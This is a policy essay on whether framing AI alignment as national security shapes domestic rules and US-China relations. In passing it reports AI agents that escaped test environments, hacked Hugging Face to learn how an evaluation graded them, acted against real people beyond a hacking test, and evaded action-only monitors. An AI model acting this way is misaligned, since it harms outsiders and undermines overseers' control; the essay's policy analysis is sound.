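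Studies of AI risk messaging suggest that people respond more to concrete harm than to a distant catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded how liberal and conservative focus groups reacted as they listened to arguments for regulation. Warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk failed to convince conservatives. After the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, both liberals and conservatives found the danger much more plausible.

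The groups supported the proposed rules in the first round too, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds and didn't assign people to versions at random, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the difference between rounds. Engagious also found some support for the rivalry explanation. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting American chips, and some conservative men feared that the United States would bind itself while China did not. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

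Official texts show what the government pays attention to. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. An AI model classified which topics each document covered and how thoroughly.

| Topic | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
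|---|---|---|
| National security, as a sector | 415 | 282 |
| Attacks on AI systems and their security weaknesses | 332 | 73 |
| AI that lacks capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 10 |

National security appears in 61 percent of the documents and misaligned AI in fewer than 6 percent. These figures don't show that officials ignore safety in general, because unreliable AI is also a safety problem and comes up nearly as often as attacks on AI systems. The few documents that mention misalignment are about as likely to go into detail as those that mention unreliable AI.

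The comparison with national security is also imperfect because Hung and colleagues count national security as a sector that AI affects, not as a risk. Their database treats some sections of bills as separate documents, so one long defense bill could add many entries. The database ends before the model escapes of 2026 and includes many bills that never passed, so it can't show which framing helps a proposal become law.

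Research on congressional hearings doesn't settle this either. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes who testified at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 and which ideas about AI recurred in the testimony. This is a reasonable way to study industry's influence on the debate, but it doesn't compare senators' positions before and after they heard a security argument. Abiri's collection of lobbying statements similarly shows that companies used national security arguments against regulation, but not that those arguments changed any votes.

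## What national security framing does to the content of alignment rules

Some people who worry about misaligned AI want the government to treat it as a national security threat, because officials already hold strong security powers. This might produce binding rules sooner, but the rules might deal mainly with hackers and biological weapons, because security agencies already know how to handle those dangers.

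### The case for recasting alignment as security

The argument has three steps:

1. Security agencies have legal authority, money and secret information that safety bodies lack.
2. A model that escapes its developer's control behaves much like a hostile actor.
3. The government can therefore use its existing security powers against such a model.

Ortega (2025) made a detailed proposal along these lines in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, written for Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. A government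 agency could then help contain the damage, investigate with extensive access to the model, and order all relevant developers to fix similar weaknesses.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help programmers who lack security training find and exploit software flaws. If a customer without that training used the model to do so, the developer would have a day to report it, even if no harm resulted.

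Ortega counts loss of control as a national security threat alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, though a more speculative one. The proposal calls an industry "security-critical" if its worst failures could kill thousands of people within months, and its examples include two accidents, Chernobyl and the 1977 collision of two airliners in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Ortega therefore uses "national security" to mean very large harm, and the scheme is mostly a safety regime with a security label. That broad meaning helps the scheme cover alignment, but it also means Congress would have to pass a new law, so the scheme doesn't rely on the third step of the argument.

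The scheme covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. However, Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases for models they use internally.

The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the Commerce Department's AI testing center and giving it high-security computing facilities.

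### What security agencies can offer

Security agencies do have useful secrets. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give the Commerce Department's testing center, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the center's agreements with them allow classified testing. Evaluators need such models because a safeguard that makes a model refuse a request also hides whether the model could have fulfilled it. Government national security experts advise the center through a task force. But the center set up that task force in November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, so the name change wasn't necessary to get their help.

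A security label has brought less money than advocates might hope. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That October, its parent department planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). That is a 9 percent cut before inflation, while the department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms.

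Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a developer to do anything. A British minister answered a parliamentary question about giving the British institute regulatory powers by pointing to future legislation (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government has yet to pass that legislation.

In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, where it sits alongside the officials responsible for AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers under a law that carries prison terms, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. In Britain, at least, an agency's legal powers seem to have little to do with how close it is to the center of government.

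### A failure with no enemy behind it

Comparing an escaped model to a hostile actor is useful to engineers because some of the same defenses work against both. It is less clear whether security law covers an escaped model.

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set, although neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. If an agent follows instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, the hacker's trick is the primary cause, so NIST wouldn't treat the result as mainly a control incident.

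NIST also separates control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both, while one that makes unauthorized payments may cause only a control incident.

Security agencies can evidently recognize a danger that doesn't come from an enemy. However, all ten recommended practices are voluntary, including notifying the government.

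Many binding security powers require a foreign adversary. Officials could use them on a loss-of-control incident only indirectly, for example by arguing that a foreign state might exploit the same weakness. The Defense Production Act is an exception, because President Biden used it to make developers report safety test results, with no foreign party involved.

The comparison with a hostile actor also fails because the motives differ. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. A government can threaten a spy with prison or impose sanctions on the country that sent the spy, but neither would deter an agent trying to raise its test score. Developers have to change how they train and test such agents, and security measures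 can limit the damage until they do.

In the summer of 2026, the British institute had its own incident when AI agents with internet access went beyond their task in a hacking test and acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and by October 1 the institute could resume most testing. Security experts helped with a pure control failure without anyone needing a new legal power.

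Containment has limits, though. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people can't contain a loss of control they can't detect, and that the ability to detect it hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

### What changed when the institutes were renamed

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. The two institutes therefore provide a rough test of whether a new name narrows the work.

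| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
| Risks in the new remit | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; risks from the models themselves | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; hidden flaws in adversaries' models |
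| Tests before renaming | Leading models before release, some jointly with the US | Leading models before release, some jointly with the UK |
| Tests since | Leading models before and after release, including for how easily monitors can catch them | American models under voluntary agreements; models from China's DeepSeek and Z.ai |
| Work on loss of control since | Alignment grants, studies of oversight | Voluntary guidance on control incidents |

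Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also quoted Kyle saying the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025), *AI Security Institute*, said the new name better reflected what the team had always done. In a letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

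Critics expected the work to narrow. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’", as UKAuthority reported. He was partly right, because the government kept bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit and said other parts of Kyle's department would deal with it. If a biased system denies someone a loan, that is a safety harm by the definition used here, but the AI Security Institute won't study it.

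Alignment fared much better, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced some of the clearest government evidence on it, despite having "security" in its name. In May 2026 *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI might become harder to audit and monitor. Developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the text where it plans them. That December, UK AISI published test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, they also evaded monitors that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,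 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

The American institute's path was less direct. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "safety". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

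Under its new remit, the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Alignment and loss of control appeared neither in the remit nor in the five priorities the center presented in March 2026, which NIST (2026) lists as adoption of AI, the international environment, competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The center's stated scope had narrowed, but the 2024 tests with Britain had also concentrated on what models could do in biology, hacking and software engineering.

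The second renaming had nothing to do with security. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" after complaining that nothing about the technology was artificial (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

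Yet within weeks the center published its guidance on control incidents, a subject its remit still doesn't mention. The hacks of the previous summer probably explain this better than the center's name or instructions do. The category of "demonstrable risks" can come to include loss of control once there has been a clear case of it.

WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the center's capacity and independence. The answers may be better evidence of its ability to study alignment than either of its name changes.

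Two institutes are too few to show what security framing does in general, and both do research and testing. A government can widen a research program with a new grant or team, but officials can't enforce a duty that a statute leaves out. If Congress required tests only for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, a developer could pass them all with a model that deceived its operators. The June 2026 executive order already has this gap. Supporters of recasting would therefore have to get loss of control written into the law, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act have tried to do.

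### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race lowers safety standards. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later pioneered formal risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. In a democracy, society then decides through its institutions how much of that risk to accept, which gives engineers a threshold to meet. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people.

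Safety engineers also set targets for protective equipment, such as a system that shuts down a reactor:

| Safety integrity level | How often the equipment may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 percent |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 percent |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 percent |
| 1 | 1 to 10 percent |

Anthropic says the filter it trained in June 2026 blocks one known jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. A failure rate just under 1 percent would put the filter at the bottom of level 2. Even that rating is generous, because an attacker, unlike a reactor fault, can keep trying.

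Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety revisionism" to mean that AI companies and AI safety organizations have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning. A traditional safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The companies apply the term to claims like a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. Ortega, in his national security case, similarly doesn't specify how large a risk would be unacceptable.

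According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the supposed race with China then serves as a reason to put these poorly tested models into military use. They fault a Pentagon task force and the British institute for measuring a model's general capabilities instead of testing it for a specific job. They also think putting security ahead of safety makes both worse. A military that adopts a commercial model, for example, gives adversaries new ways to attack, such as tampering with the model's training data.

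The paper's argument is strongest for military systems, which already had safety standards that officials could relax. It is weaker for frontier models in general, because no government had set a threshold that arms-race rhetoric could lower. The paper documents both the rhetoric and the weak tests but doesn't show that one caused the other. Starr's career suggests that rivalry need not lower standards, since Americans set strict thresholds for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

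Defenders of the newer methods can reply that a general-purpose model has no single use to test, and that the record is too short for anyone to calculate a credible probability of failure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI also wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The reply is reasonable on method, but it concedes much of the criticism, since companies would keep training models that they can't yet show to be safe by the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

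Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed claims about autonomous models as speculative. That was easier to defend in April 2025, before models from two companies hacked outsiders without being instructed to. Their question about who should decide how much risk is acceptable is still a good one, and classified testing makes it harder to answer because the public can't debate a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

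### Secrecy, discretion and speed

Some secrecy is useful. A published test for biological weapons skills might teach readers something dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass any test whose questions they had seen, including tests for deception. But a government can hide the questions and still publish what a test measures, the score a model needs to pass and how each model did. The White House has instead kept its whole review framework private.

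Secrecy harms alignment research more than weapons research, because outside researchers have to check whether a method for catching a deceptive model works. The British institute published its monitoring results and an account of its own agents' misbehavior, and other laboratories can learn from both. An agency that treated every weakness in a model as a national secret would protect the public from some attackers but would also hide those weaknesses from people who might fix them.

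Discretion over individual companies can also discourage honest reporting. A developer is usually the first to learn that its model has misbehaved, so any reporting scheme depends on its honesty. If officials can respond by shutting off one company's product, as they did with Anthropic's in June, an honest report becomes a commercial risk. American aviation reduces this problem by separating reporting and investigation from regulation. Pilots can report many mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't license them, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't write rules or impose fines. Ortega takes aviation as a model, but the proposal appears to let one agency both investigate incidents and order changes. Separating those powers would probably produce franker reports.

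Security agencies are also customers of AI developers, and a defense ministry may want a model to follow orders that the public may want it to refuse. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that restrictions a developer trains into a model can count as a supply chain risk. If a department that buys these models also decided what "aligned" meant for the whole industry, the word could come to mean obedience to the government.

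Weak court review makes these problems harder to correct, because a company that officials single out may lose weeks of sales before any judge looks at the evidence.

Despite these costs, security powers have the advantage of speed, which matters a great deal when an agent is already running uncontrolled on the internet or a developer is about to publish dangerous weights. Speed matters much less for deciding what an alignment test should measure, because that takes months of research whatever powers the agency has. A government could therefore keep fast powers for emergencies and set permanent duties through ordinary public rulemaking, roughly as the FRONTIER Act would.

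## What national security framing does to relations between rival states

A country's own alignment rules protect it only partly, because a model that escaped control abroad could still do damage at home. No government can remove that danger alone, so the effect of national security framing on relations between rivals, especially the United States and China, may matter as much as its effect on domestic law.

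### Protecting a nation and protecting humanity

In the usual view of national security, a country becomes safer by being stronger than its enemies. That doesn't work for humanity as a whole, which is safe from a man-made catastrophe only if everyone able to cause one refrains. National security and humanity's security still overlap, since a catastrophe that ended civilization would destroy every nation too. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that failing to protect humanity would also defeat the core purpose of national security, which is survival.

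National security and AI safety conflict when a measure makes one country stronger but the world more dangerous. Suppose a government can have a powerful model six months before its rival by skipping the tests for deception. The country gains an advantage if the model is safe, but if it isn't, people everywhere may suffer from a risk that one government took.

*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains why macrosecuritization, which aims to protect something larger than a state, is rare. States can easily present each other as threats, but it is harder to persuade an audience to act on a warning made on behalf of everyone. Macrosecuritization doesn't always unite people. In the Cold War, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life against the other. But it can push smaller rivalries into the background, as the Cold War did with old quarrels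 in Western Europe. If Washington and Beijing both came to fear uncontrolled AI more than they feared each other, they could cooperate on it and stay rivals in everything else.

A state can also claim to speak for humanity while proposing terms that favor itself. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a security policy centered on humanity's survival would safeguard humanity or globalize power. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy is a reason to take that question seriously.

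### Sears's explanation

Shortly before he died in March 2023, the Canadian international relations scholar Nathan Sears finished a dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to act against threats to humanity. In its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the outcome depends on how the great powers come to see a danger. They can reach agreement if they see it as a threat to humanity, but if the view that it is a matter of national survival prevails, "fear of 'the Other'" outweighs fear of the danger itself.

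Three conditions influence which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power is among states
- how much influence domestic groups have over the government, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threat

Sears surveyed ten episodes, including nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change, and studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The survey includes partial successes, such as the agreement to protect the ozone layer, so it avoids the common mistake of studying only failures. The AI case can't test the theory yet because its outcome is still unknown.

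The theory may also be circular. Sears defines failure as a state response too weak to reduce or neutralize the danger. If the main evidence that national security thinking prevailed is that governments put their own power first, the explanation is nearly the same as the outcome. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders believed before they decided, and evidence that they would have decided differently under another framing.

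### Atomic energy, 1946

In early 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, proposed handing the most dangerous parts of the technology to the United Nations. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress trusted him, presented a tougher version at the UN in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a Soviet plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes all three plans.

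| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous work | A UN authority owns the mines and runs the plants | A UN authority runs only the dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | States keep control; two UN committees oversee the agreement |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the authority exists | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
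| Breaches | Plants spread among countries, so that a collapse favors nobody | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punished under each state's own laws; veto kept |

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to see both cards before deciding whether the United States would keep playing. Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm almost at once and rely on a committee whose work the Soviet Union could veto.

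That December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

The failure seems to support Sears strongly, since American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and Stalin wanted one of his own. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge it "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Some of these were also forms of national security thinking, such as the American belief that the bomb was a "winning weapon" in diplomacy. Others would have made agreement hard under any framing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets and weaknesses, and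 any plan carried out in stages would have given one side an advantage before it was complete.

Stalin's attitude is the strongest reason to doubt that a different framing in Washington would have changed the outcome. Historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control, so a more generous American offer might also have failed. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given up building a bomb.

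American overconfidence also contributed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium to catch up soon. Many officials therefore saw little reason to fear an arms race, but the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only three more years.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work, gives more weight to timing. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded of the danger to humanity, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time more people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around nuclear weapons and found them hard to give up. If AI follows this pattern, states will have the least to give up while the danger is still in dispute,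 which is also when agreement is hardest to reach.

### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 on humanitarian grounds, warning publicly that they could cause global epidemics. Officials also had military reasons. The weapons were unreliable in battle, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and if germ warfare became accepted, poorer states would have a cheap way to threaten the country. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the next year.

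The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons program in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

This case doesn't fit a simple reading of Sears. National security reasoning helped produce the agreement, but it also led the Soviet Union to cheat. How much each government valued the weapon seems to have mattered more than the framing. Nixon gave up a weapon the American military thought it could do without. Neither government thinks it can do without advanced AI, so the atomic case is probably the better guide.

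The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is still imperfect. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, that verifying AI limits is harder than detecting nuclear tests, and that people have not seen AI destroy a city, as they saw nuclear weapons do. Additional nuclear weapons also add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas nobody knows of a similar point for AI. These differences make agreement on AI harder. But today's great powers know far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, which makes agreement easier.

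### "Situational Awareness" and the reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" is the best-known case for treating advanced AI as a national security project. He argued that AI able to do the work of AI researchers could plausibly arrive by 2027 and would soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He concluded that the US government would have to take charge of development and keep the model weights from Chinese spies.

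The essay also argues for racing on safety grounds. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could use perhaps six months of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage, but with only two months it would have to rush. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable, so the extra months would help a lot.

In July 2024 the researcher Gideon Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner's essay was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. Futerman used Sears's theory and counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay but only six of "humanity". The count shows little beyond what Aschenbrenner emphasized. Futerman's better argument is that a government that has come to see supremacy in AI as a condition of survival is unlikely to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Most scientists on the American atomic bomb project kept working after it became clear that Germany had no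 bomb, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" that didn't exist.

Futerman also pointed out that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner assumes, a rival about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack first.

Futerman's preferred alternatives, such as a moratorium or a single international project, would need the kind of agreement that failed in 1946. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words, too few for so important an option, but Futerman doesn't show that one is achievable. Some of Aschenbrenner's advice also makes sense without a race. Protecting model weights from theft is useful whichever of them is right, and a government can require it through ordinary law.

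### A trap or a dilemma of trust

Futerman and Corin Katzke developed the argument about preemptive attack in *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the start of 2025. It accepts the main assumptions of people who want to race and draws the opposite conclusion:

1. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational and put their own survival first.
3. A state that expects to lose the race therefore has reason to attack before it ends.
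4. States in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build.
5. Racing therefore threatens the survival it is supposed to protect, and each state would do better if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easy to see with numbers. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one state:

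| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 in a trust dilemma, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Racing is better in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does, but in a trust dilemma the right choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds. An agreement with good inspections could raise *p* above that level, but it wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

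The dispute is therefore about whether winning the race alone is worse than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks the winner would probably lose control of its AI should agree that it is, while someone who thinks alignment would take a few months' work, as Aschenbrenner does, may well disagree. National security framing makes agreement between rival states less likely if it leads officials to overrate the benefits of winning and underrate the risk of losing control. It could help if officials instead feared what their own side might build.

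### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues for restraint on security grounds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reject both an all-out American race and a voluntary moratorium that nobody could enforce.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, or lose control of it. Large AI projects are also easy to disrupt. A rival could spy on a project, corrupt its training runs, hack its data centers or, at worst, bomb them. Each side would therefore expect a bid for dominance to fail and have less reason to attempt one. This is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The strategy also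 includes keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and making chips domestically.

The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose a lone racer would score 5, but only 2 if the rival sabotaged the project. If sabotage works with probability *s*, racing alone is worth 5 − 3*s* on average, which is less than the 4 for mutual restraint in the scores above when *s* is greater than one-third. Fear of attack could then turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even if neither state cares about humanity.

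The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence could look much like ordinary commercial training, and a breakthrough in software might be invisible from outside. A government might therefore act too late or bomb a harmless data center. Nuclear deterrence also relies on punishing an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, perhaps repeatedly, because sabotage seldom does more than delay a project. Developers who expected sabotage would have reason to hide and scatter their computers, which would make the threat weaker and later inspections harder.

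To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities and let others see more of what they are doing. These are sensible ideas, but states that could agree on them would already be well on the way to arms control. The strategy's main contribution is to show that thinking about national security needn't lead to a race, but it doesn't show that the resulting standoff would be stable.

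### From racing to deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that race framing weakens safety rules on both sides. Each government fears that oversight will make it lose the lead, so each loosens its rules, and both end up with more dangerous systems. Abiri doubts that either side's lead would last, and the American mistake about Soviet physics supports that doubt.

Abiri disputes the belief that regulation slows developers a lot, citing regulators who became faster. The median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms. British financial companies that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" got authorization in 40 percent less time. These examples show that a regulator can work quickly if it has enough staff and clear procedures, but even a ten-month review would be a long delay in AI. Abiri also concedes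 that bad rules do harm, and gives the example of American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

The most important assumption is that a lead adds more to security than oversight would, since even a short lead could be worth having if it were decisive. Abiri replies that unregulated development spreads hacking tools and knowledge of biological weapons to a country's enemies, and makes it more likely that someone will deploy a system nobody can control. This reply is convincing for capabilities that leak or that companies publish, but less so for a model kept secure inside one laboratory, where the main danger is the model itself.

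Race framing has influenced American policy. When Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, the White House described the order's requirements as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. But the framing has not prevented all regulation. A proposed halt on state AI laws failed in the Senate, although its supporters had warned that China would otherwise win.

### The premise that China doesn't regulate

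Chinese companies face safety rules, including a filing system for public chatbots, though many American arguments against such rules assume they face none. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials assessed it, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

China has its own version of the race, however. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders to master advanced chips and other core technologies, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, considers Chinese regulation deliberately lenient where strict rules would slow the country's companies.

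An American opponent of safety rules could more accurately say that China strictly controls what its models may say but does little to stop them from escaping control. That is mostly true, and it means that an American duty to test for loss of control would have no close Chinese equivalent. But such a duty wouldn't necessarily give China the lead, because Chinese companies already spend time and money complying with other rules. The relevant comparison is between the total burden of regulation in each country, rather than the rules on one particular danger.

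### Limits that rivals have accepted

Rivals have often limited their weapons for national security. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting their defenses against ballistic missiles, because each feared that effective defenses would tempt the other to strike first. Both could check compliance with satellites, without letting inspectors in. Such agreements depend on continued political support. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

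The United States and China have reached one notable understanding on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments had an obvious interest in this, since an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both. The statement isn't binding and has no means of verification, and it probably didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted to do. It shows that the two can acknowledge a shared danger, but a limit on training frontier models would require much more of them.

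Broader talks have gone less well. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions, including the chip controls. A security measure against China had thus become an obstacle to talks about safety. China had also signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023, but Abiri notes that governments there firmly committed only to another meeting. Abiri attributes such weak results to rivalry, because neither government wants a rule that might restrain it more than the other.

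### The American position in autumn 2026

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of "all Americans". Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led trade talks with China in 2025.

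The announcement is national framing in Sears's terms, because it names one country to protect and makes leadership the goal. The task force's work may be broader, since Trump also told it to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The task force's first visible result, the December deadlines for companies to hire outside auditors, concerned the safety of American models and had little to do with China.

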